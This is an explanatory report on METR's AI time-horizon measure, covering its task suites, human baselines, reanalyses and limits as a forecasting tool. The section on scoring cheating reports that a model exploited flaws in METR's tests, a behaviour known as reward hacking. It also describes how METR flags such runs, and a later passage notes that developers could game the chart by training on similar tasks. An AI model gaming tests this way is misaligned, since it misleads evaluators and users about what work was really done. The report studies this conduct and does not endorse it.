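# Can AI time horizons predict when major capabilities will arrive?

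## What a time horizon is and how it entered forecasting

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its researchers found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters soon began to extend that trend from tasks of an hour or two to month-long projects, and from there to the automation of AI research.

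Much depends on what the number measures, which is narrower than its name suggests.

### How METR defines the measure

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about 3 seconds, is to pick the shell script (a small program for a computer's command line) from run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. In a 56-minute task, the programmer has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. In one of the 8-hour tasks, the programmer has to make a program for testing trades against past data about thirty times faster by writing custom code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors.

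Those durations are human completion times. METR timed skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, on most of the tasks, and its researchers estimated the times for the rest. The baseliners knew the field but had no prior knowledge of the particular task. METR leaves out failed attempts. Where several baseliners succeeded, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would.

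Each AI system then attempts the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study, and the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task with human completion time t, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes.

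The doubling time comes from a second fit. The researchers plot each system's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the date its developer announced it. A straight line on that plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### The problem it was meant to solve

Researchers usually track AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Scores start low, but developers improve their systems, and before long the best ones get nearly everything right. The benchmark is then "saturated" and can no longer separate a good system from a better one. Thomas Kwa, the METR paper's first author, wrote in a January 2026 METR note that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, which is roughly how long such a test stays useful. GPQA, a set of science questions at about PhD level, is typical. In *AI is advancing far faster than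 our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) put the leading score on its Diamond set at about 85%, up from 75% in December 2024.

A harder test then replaces the old one, and nobody can combine the two sets of scores into a single trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013, who might have guessed the scores for 2015 but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

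Any task that a person can finish has a duration, so METR could use human time to put GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same axis as models that write working software. But the method still needs tasks long enough that the strongest systems fail at them, and the old problem of saturation has returned. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version as nearly saturated. The next update came in November, with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

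David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper and of GPQA, explained why time horizons use task length rather than difficulty in an interview with Filan recorded in September 2025, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said models could already solve Olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he called that idea "mushy". Filan worried that this compresses real differences in difficulty. People who can multiply 67 by 34 on paper take a couple of minutes, and people who can solve an easy differential equation take about as long, yet the equation is in a clear sense harder. Rein accepted that the question is open. Treating a time horizon as a general scale of difficulty goes beyond what it was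 designed to measure.

### From Ngo's proposal to METR's chart

The idea of rating AI by human time is older than METR's data. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposed treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work) as a matter of degree instead of a single threshold. He defined a "t-AGI" as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at trivia and at recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at problem sets and at most tasks in white-collar jobs, such as diagnosing patients. The tasks for a one-month AGI include founding a startup, writing a new operating system and making scientific discoveries. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute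 AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

In the comments under the post, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double every five and a half months. This put coherent work over several days six or seven years away, though he called the guess "very haphazard". Another commenter expected growth to be slow at first and then accelerate as AI took over part of AI research. This disagreement about whether the growth rate would increase began about two years before METR published a trend.

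A third commenter, who had once helped design a new kind of lidar (a laser rangefinder), raised an objection that still applies to METR's version. A person might take a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to do original research on an unfamiliar device, but he thought that AI would soon do the first and that language models would never do the second. In his view, the kind of work matters far more than how long it takes. Ngo conceded that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time. He claimed only that it would become able to do them closer together than one would expect without his framework. A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will complete "month-long projects" in general needs a stronger claim.

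("Horizon length" also appears in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, but there it is an input to an estimate of the computing power that training would need, not a score that any existing system has earned.)

Kwa and colleagues kept Ngo's unit but changed nearly everything else. Ngo's system has to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, whereas METR's has to reach a passing score on only half of a set of software and research tasks. A one-month horizon in METR's sense is therefore a much weaker achievement than a one-month AGI, as the METR paper notes in a footnote. The chart became better known than this distinction. In *Against the METR graph*, which is hostile to the method, Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Bengio and colleagues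 cited the rise in time horizons in their update for policymakers to the International AI Safety Report. By April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors were also studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or tapering off.

### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human. Kwa wrote his January 2026 note for METR because he kept seeing the same misreadings, most commonly that a system with a five-hour time horizon can work alone for five hours. An AI system that completes a five-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person would, and a system that runs all night may have done only tasks that a person could finish quickly. The hours also don't add up across separate tasks. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of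 Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task, in METR's sense, is one that nobody could split among many workers, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

Another misreading is that the number applies to all tasks of that length. Kwa reports that time horizons for visual computer use, where the system has to read a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, task length does not always predict a model's success. OpenAI found on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should be a decent proxy for hours of work. Kwa writes that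 he still does not know why.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, some of which a system completes reliably and others only sometimes or never. METR's example is GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell which kind a new task is, which is one reason a horizon of X hours doesn't mean that all work shorter than X can be handed over to the system. Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that measuring a horizon at 99% would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of task lengths. METR has nothing close to that. Its 80% horizons also depend on the 50% ones, because it derives both from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers.

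A time horizon also depends on who is timed. METR compares its baseliners, the people whose completion times it uses, to a new hire or freelance contractor who is competent but has never seen the project. A task that METR rates at eight hours would often take less time for an employee who knows the code.

The measurement is also rough. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5, but he still defends the slope over several years.

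### A level, a rate and a threshold

His preference for the slope makes sense given what goes into the forecast. The forecast has three inputs: a level, which is the best time horizon today; a growth rate, expressed as a doubling time; and a threshold, which is the horizon at which the forecaster assumes the capability has arrived.

arrival date = today + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ level)

Cotra, who has since joined METR, used the first two in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She didn't need a threshold because she was forecasting the horizon itself. The best measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than the long-run trend.

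Using time horizons to forecast when a capability will arrive requires choosing a threshold horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of work, or 167 hours. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The threshold is 91 times as long, or six and a half doublings away. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in early 2029. If METR had overstated o3's horizon tenfold, that date would slip by 23 months, about as much as halving the doubling time would bring it forward. Even a large error in the measured horizon shifts the date fairly little because the date depends on the horizon's logarithm, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

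The forecast date also depends on the logarithm of the threshold horizon, so choosing a month when the truth is a year makes the forecast only about two years too early. But this holds only if some horizon on METR's tasks does correspond to the capability. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), objects that even if the trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI.

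METR gives two reasons for choosing a month, and neither is conclusive. The first is Ngo's list of what a one-month AGI could do, which describes the stronger kind of system. The second is that new employees begin to be useful after about a month, so a system with a one-month horizon might pick up the context of a job as they do. But METR's tasks are self-contained by design, so success on them is poor evidence of that ability. Kwa himself calls speculation about very long horizons "fraught". None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so the results can't show whether a three-year horizon would mean three years of work with a manager's usual feedback or with none. Readers who thought the paper predicted AGI within five years, the misreading that Second Thoughts set out to correct, had assumed a threshold that the data don't establish.

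### In the laboratory, on release and in use

A forecaster also has to say which event the date refers to. METR dates each system by its public announcement and publishes horizons only for public models, often after a delay, so a date read off its trend is a release date.

A capability exists inside a company before it reaches the public. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 reviewing internal data at the AI company Anthropic, including test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) Leaving out internal models can change the apparent rate of progress as well as the apparent level. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still claim from public models alone that the pace of progress had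 not changed apart from a single jump, but not once internal models are included. Although his evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from time horizons, a horizon trend built on public models also leaves out the internal ones.

Companies adopt AI capabilities after they arrive, sometimes much later. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's range in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over the work. Ord separates forecasts of what AI could do from forecasts of what it will do. He compares even a superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate who still lacks the practical experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He estimates that such a system would need from six months to twenty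 years before it could do senior work, depending on the job. A tenfold error in the level of the time horizon would shift a forecast by two years, which is small compared with the upper end of that range.

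## Experiments that time people and AI on the same tasks

The level and the growth rate in a time-horizon forecast both come from experiments in which people and AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR has used three task suites: TH1 (March 2025), TH1.1 (January 2026) and TH2 (November 2026). Horizons grew exponentially on all three, but their levels have been less steady. A change of suite cut one system's horizon by more than half, and by spring 2026 the best systems were solving so many of the longest tasks that METR could no longer say how long their horizons were.

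### Timing the people

Kwa and colleagues drew the 170 tasks of TH1 from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine learning research, all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66 for this study and called them software atomic actions, or SWAA. Each is a single step of a programmer's work, such as picking the right file, and takes between one and 30 seconds. METR needed tasks this short to measure models from before 2023, whose horizons were only seconds long.

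A computer program scores every task, which limits the suite to work that a program can check.

The human times come from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench. METR uses times only from successful attempts, so it discards about half of the human data on the longer tasks. METR's researchers estimated the time themselves for 21 of the HCAST tasks.

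RE-Bench problems, by contrast, have no natural finishing point, because a person can always improve the result a little more, such as by making a model train faster. METR therefore counted each problem as an eight-hour task and set the passing mark at the average score that people reached in runs of seven to nine hours.

### Turning successes into a horizon

Kwa and colleagues then gave the tasks to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025, and to four more slightly behind the frontier. Each model worked inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and feeds the results back to it, and attempted each task about eight times. The researchers converted continuous scores to a pass or a fail, and for HCAST they used the target score the baseliners had to reach.

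Some tasks are variations on one another, and a model that can do one can probably do the rest. METR groups such tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

An example with invented numbers shows how passes and failures produce a horizon. Suppose a system passes 80% of its runs on tasks that take people 15 minutes, and 20% of its runs on tasks that take them four hours. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:4, a factor of 16, as the tasks become 16 times longer. In METR's formula, that corresponds to a steepness β of 1 (with natural logarithms). The odds are even, a 50% success rate, on tasks four times longer than 15 minutes, so the 50% horizon, h, is one hour. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of that. A flatter curve would widen the gap. At β = 0.8, the 80% horizon would be almost six times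 shorter than the 50% horizon.

With results on 170 tasks, no curve passes through every point, so a program picks the h and β that best fit the passes and failures. Kwa and colleagues describe the fit as fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take longer. The jump complicates a trend that starts in 2019, because the early horizons rest on one kind of task and the later ones on another. So they also fitted a trend to the models of 2023 to 2025 without the SWAA tasks and extended it backwards. It agreed with the trend since 2019, though growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster.

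### The 2025 result

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all the frontier models and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They obtained the interval by bootstrapping, which meant recalculating the doubling time on 10,000 random samples, drawn with repeats, of their task families, tasks and runs.

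The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at practically the same rate, doubling every 204 days. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds a fixed delay to a forecast. A factor of four to six is 2 to 2.6 doublings, or about 14 to 18 months at the 2025 rate.

METR trusts the slope of its trend more than any single horizon because every model takes the same test. Tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while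 the horizons changed much more.

The argument only covers errors that affect all models alike. An error that grows with task length would lengthen recent models' horizons more than older models' and make the trend line steeper.

The researchers also read 63 failed runs to see what had changed. Of the 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 happened because the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. Only 2 of the 32 failures by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had this cause, but 16 happened because o1 gave up too early, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The two sets of failures aren't quite comparable, since o1 was failing at harder tasks.

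### Repeating the measurement elsewhere

To test whether the seven-month doubling time held beyond the tasks METR had chosen, Kwa and colleagues measured horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from large open-source software projects. Annotators had already estimated how long each problem would take an engineer. Horizons again grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

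Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates were too low for the easiest problems. The annotators imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, but METR's contractors were new to it and took much longer than estimated on those problems. Weaker models solve mainly easy problems, so the low estimates would have made their horizons too short and the improvement from weaker to stronger models look steeper than it was. This explanation may well be right, and it shows that estimated times can change the doubling time itself. That matters for METR's later suites because they rely on estimates for most of their long tasks.

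METR has also compared time horizons across other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differ greatly in length. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Kwa, for example, puts the horizon for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every seven months, visual computer use would trail software by three to four years, so a forecast for one domain cannot assume the horizon measured in another.

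### A larger suite in January 2026

TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that made them easy to pass without doing the work. METR then remeasured 14 models. The table gives their horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals, where METR listed a value for comparison.

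| System | TH1 | TH1.1, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | – |
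| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The added long tasks narrowed the uncertainty in estimates for the strongest models, as METR intended. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

The revisions lowered the horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, but raised GPT-5's by 55%. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR did not remeasure any of the models from before 2023, so the early part of that line still uses the old results.

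METR notes that the new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but explains that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. Replacing only part of the suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, because it has no strict rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite better overall.

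At the same time, METR switched the software it runs the tests on from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. When METR ran the old tasks on both, some models' horizons differed noticeably. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small share of the overall revisions to the switch, and all of these differences fit inside the published intervals. Still, a 30% lead of one model over another may reflect a change of software rather than progress.

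### When the hard tasks run out

METR first estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours, as the technology site Aigazine reported. In early March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to METR (2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The horizons of the recent models in the table above were therefore also somewhat too high.

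That was still twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that nobody could tell whether this jump was real. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, because the failures set the upper limit, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

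The invented example from earlier shows why the numbers become so unstable. Suppose a stronger system passes 95% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, and the suite has nothing longer than four hours. The 50% point now lies beyond the longest task, so it has to be estimated by extending the curve. If the system passes 75% of its runs on the four-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of about 21 hours. At 80% the horizon is 47 hours, and at 85% it is more than 210. A gain of ten percentage points on the longest tasks therefore multiplies the horizon by about ten. METR's suite has tasks longer than four hours, but so few that a handful of results can have a similar effect.

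METR reached the ceiling of its task suite in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This lower bound can't show whether growth is speeding up, because the true horizon could be 17 hours or 60, and those imply very different trends since February.

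METR's data also has gaps unrelated to the ceiling. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, METR does not measure every release, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. A forecaster who wanted an up-to-date trend in the summer of 2026 had few usable points for the newest models, which matter most.

### How to score cheating

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this in every evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

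This adjustment had made little difference for most models, but it determined the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited flaws in METR's tests, and its horizon was either 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those runs. The two figures differ by a factor of about 25, or more than four and a half doublings, which would take well over a year even at the fastest rate METR had measured.

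Neither way of scoring measures quite what a forecaster wants. Counting an exploited test as a pass gives the model credit for work it did not do, while counting it as a failure gives the model no credit even where it could have done the work honestly. Failure is the better measure for someone who wants to hand over a week's work, since they can't use work that only looks finished. To find out what the model is able to do, someone would need to fix the flaws in the tasks and run them again.

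The choice matters more near the ceiling because a few runs on long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50% there, and those are the runs METR has to rescore.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published its results on TH2, which has longer and more open-ended tasks than the earlier suites. Kinniment and colleagues limited the update to public models and to capabilities relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research.

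The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, which is two doublings short of the one-month threshold that Kwa and colleagues chose. o3 was six and a half doublings short when they measured it.

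"About a work week" is a journalist's round figure, though, and a forecaster would want METR's confidence interval before comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. The two estimates also come from different task suites. GPT-5's estimated time horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1, even though the model was the same, so the change of suite could account for part of the rise from 12 hours to 40.

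The original doubling time, published in March 2025, was seven months, measured over the years since 2019. News accounts of the update gave it as four months, which makes progress look almost steady when compared with the new figure of 3.6 months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. The new figure, about 110 days, is shorter than that estimate but longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for the period since 2024. It therefore supports the view that growth has been faster in recent years than over the whole series, but it doesn't indicate a further speed-up during 2026.

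METR also set tasks that call for judgment, and on these the models did worse than people. In one, the models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal adds that OpenAI has acknowledged the same kind of gap in its own data.

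MIT Technology Review linked the gap to how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear and people may disagree about whether the choice succeeded. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the magazine he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding will take much more work.

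For forecasting, these results matter at least as much as the new doubling time. A forecaster who uses time horizons to predict when AI research will be automated has to assume that horizons on checkable tasks are informative about the whole job, which includes deciding what to test. The results show that a model can finish a week's worth of checkable work and still fail to design a useful test. Two tasks are too few to show how far judgment lags behind, and finding out whether the gap is closing would require results from several generations of models.

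### Objections to the human side

Witkin criticizes the human times, arguing that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" and has been less open about this than about its use of artificial tasks. He is right that the sample is small. The 286 successful attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench cover a little over 80 tasks, or between three and four per task, and METR treats the average time for each task as if it were exact.

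METR's own evidence shows that the choice of people to time can greatly bias the results. Kwa and colleagues timed two groups on a small set of pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from METR's internal projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore responds to critics by specifying which people its horizons describe, and it concedes in its guidance that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need.

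A forecaster who cares about replacing experienced employees should shorten the horizon by this factor of 5 to 18. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which at 131 days each delays the date by 10 to 18 months. But this correction works only if experience saves the same proportion of time on short tasks as on long ones. It may save a larger proportion on long ones, because a month-long project requires much more context than a task of a few seconds. If so, horizons measured against experienced employees have also been growing more slowly than METR's.

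Discarding the failed attempts may cause an error in the other direction. Where half the people fail, those who finish are probably quicker or better suited to the task than the rest. The recorded time is then too short for a typical professional, and an AI system gets too little credit for completing the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger baseliners to the harder tasks, but the public data don't show whether it did.

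METR has not timed people on most of its longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 rated at eight hours or more, METR had timed people on 5 and used estimates for the other 26. TH1 had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks, so TH1.1 added long tasks without increasing the number with measured times. Few long tasks are timed because one attempt at a 30-hour task costs most of a week's pay for a skilled professional and may well fail.

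SWE-bench Verified showed that biased estimates can distort a trend. If, for illustration, METR's estimates for long tasks were twice as long as they should be while its times for short tasks were right, the newest models' measured gains would include one doubling that never happened. Two years at 89 days per doubling contain about eight doublings, and removing one raises the doubling time to roughly 100 days. Most forecasts could tolerate an error of that size, but nobody knows whether the real error is that small, and TH2 goes further into the range where METR has to estimate task times.

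Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, make the more basic objection that human time is not a valid measure of how difficult a task is for a machine. Timing more people would not answer this objection, because it would apply even if METR knew every human time exactly.

METR replies that human time works in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's summary of its 2025 study, reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. The logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. METR's explanation is that AI systems seem to have more trouble stringing together many actions than with the knowledge or skill needed for any one step, and tasks that take people longer usually involve more steps.

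This is a good answer for the tasks in the suite, but METR's comparison across domains shows its limits. A model that can do programming tasks that take people hours can fail at visual computer tasks that take them ten minutes. The models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks (the average correlation between them is about 0.73), so some tasks are harder for AI systems in general, and human time captures only part of that difficulty. Item response theory would estimate this shared difficulty directly from the models' results, but the estimate would not be in hours, so a forecaster could not compare it with a month of work.

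Forecasts of time horizons of a month or more also depend on the link between human completion time and AI success holding for tasks longer than nearly all those METR has timed. METR could hardly check this because it had measured times for only five of TH1.1's longest tasks.

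## What other statistical analyses of the same results show

METR publishes the passes and failures from its test runs, along with the human time for each task, so anyone can reanalyse them under different assumptions. METR and several statisticians and bloggers have done so. In most of these analyses the doubling time changes little, but the horizons of single systems often change by a third or more. Nobody has been able to tell from the data whether growth is exponential or faster.

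### How far the horizons move

METR's own test appeared in a March 2026 note by the statistician Alexander Barry. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was closest to the end of the task suite and so depended most on the choice of curve.

METR's standard curve is very sensitive to results on easy tasks. It predicts that a strong system will almost certainly succeed at any task that takes a person a minute or two, but even strong systems sometimes fail these tasks. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that prove wrong, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. For a system near the top of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Barry showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the system's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9,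 while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

He then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. For recent systems, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He compared their predictions using cross-validation, which meant leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and testing it on the missing family. The version that predicted best gave every system the same steepness, β. The 80% horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so a forecaster learns nothing by extrapolating the two separately.

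The human times are another source of error, and the one Barry felt least sure about. He estimated that 80% of single baseliner attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task toward the top of the suite. The errors there don't average out, so horizons near the ceiling come out too long.

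To estimate how much too long the horizons were, Barry added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but he could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. When he instead capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

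ErnestScribbler, by contrast, found that counting the failed human attempts that METR leaves out raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The same reanalysis also accounted for the uncertainty in each human time, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, a modest addition to intervals that were already very wide. A systematic error would matter more. If the baseliners as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

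These errors are tolerable for a forecast. If time horizons double every 131 days, Barry's 36% cut delays a predicted date by about twelve weeks, counting the failed attempts brings it forward by seven to ten weeks, and a factor of 2.3 shifts it by about five months. The errors matter more to someone deciding today whether to give Opus 4.6 a six-hour job, because the estimates fall on both sides of six hours once Barry combines his corrections.

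### Too few tasks of the right length

All of these corrections keep METR's choice of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. A few months earlier, *how to game the metr plot*, by the pseudonymous blogger shash42 (2025), had shown that this choice matters so much because TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best horizons during 2025.

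A few tasks can substantially lower a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours. There were only six of those tasks, and most were capture-the-flag contests, in which the player has to break into a computer system. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had held back from training its models in hacking for safety reasons. If so, that policy partly explains the 59-minute estimate.

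The blogger shash42 worried more about training on similar tasks. The published description of HCAST gives the topic of every task, and most of those in the one-to-four-hour range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning jobs. A developer could buy or generate thousands of training problems of the same kind. shash42 doesn't accuse any company of doing this to improve its place on METR's chart, since companies already have commercial reasons to improve at both subjects. But horizons would then grow fastest on the work that companies are training for, and a forecaster who applied the trend to other work would overestimate progress there.

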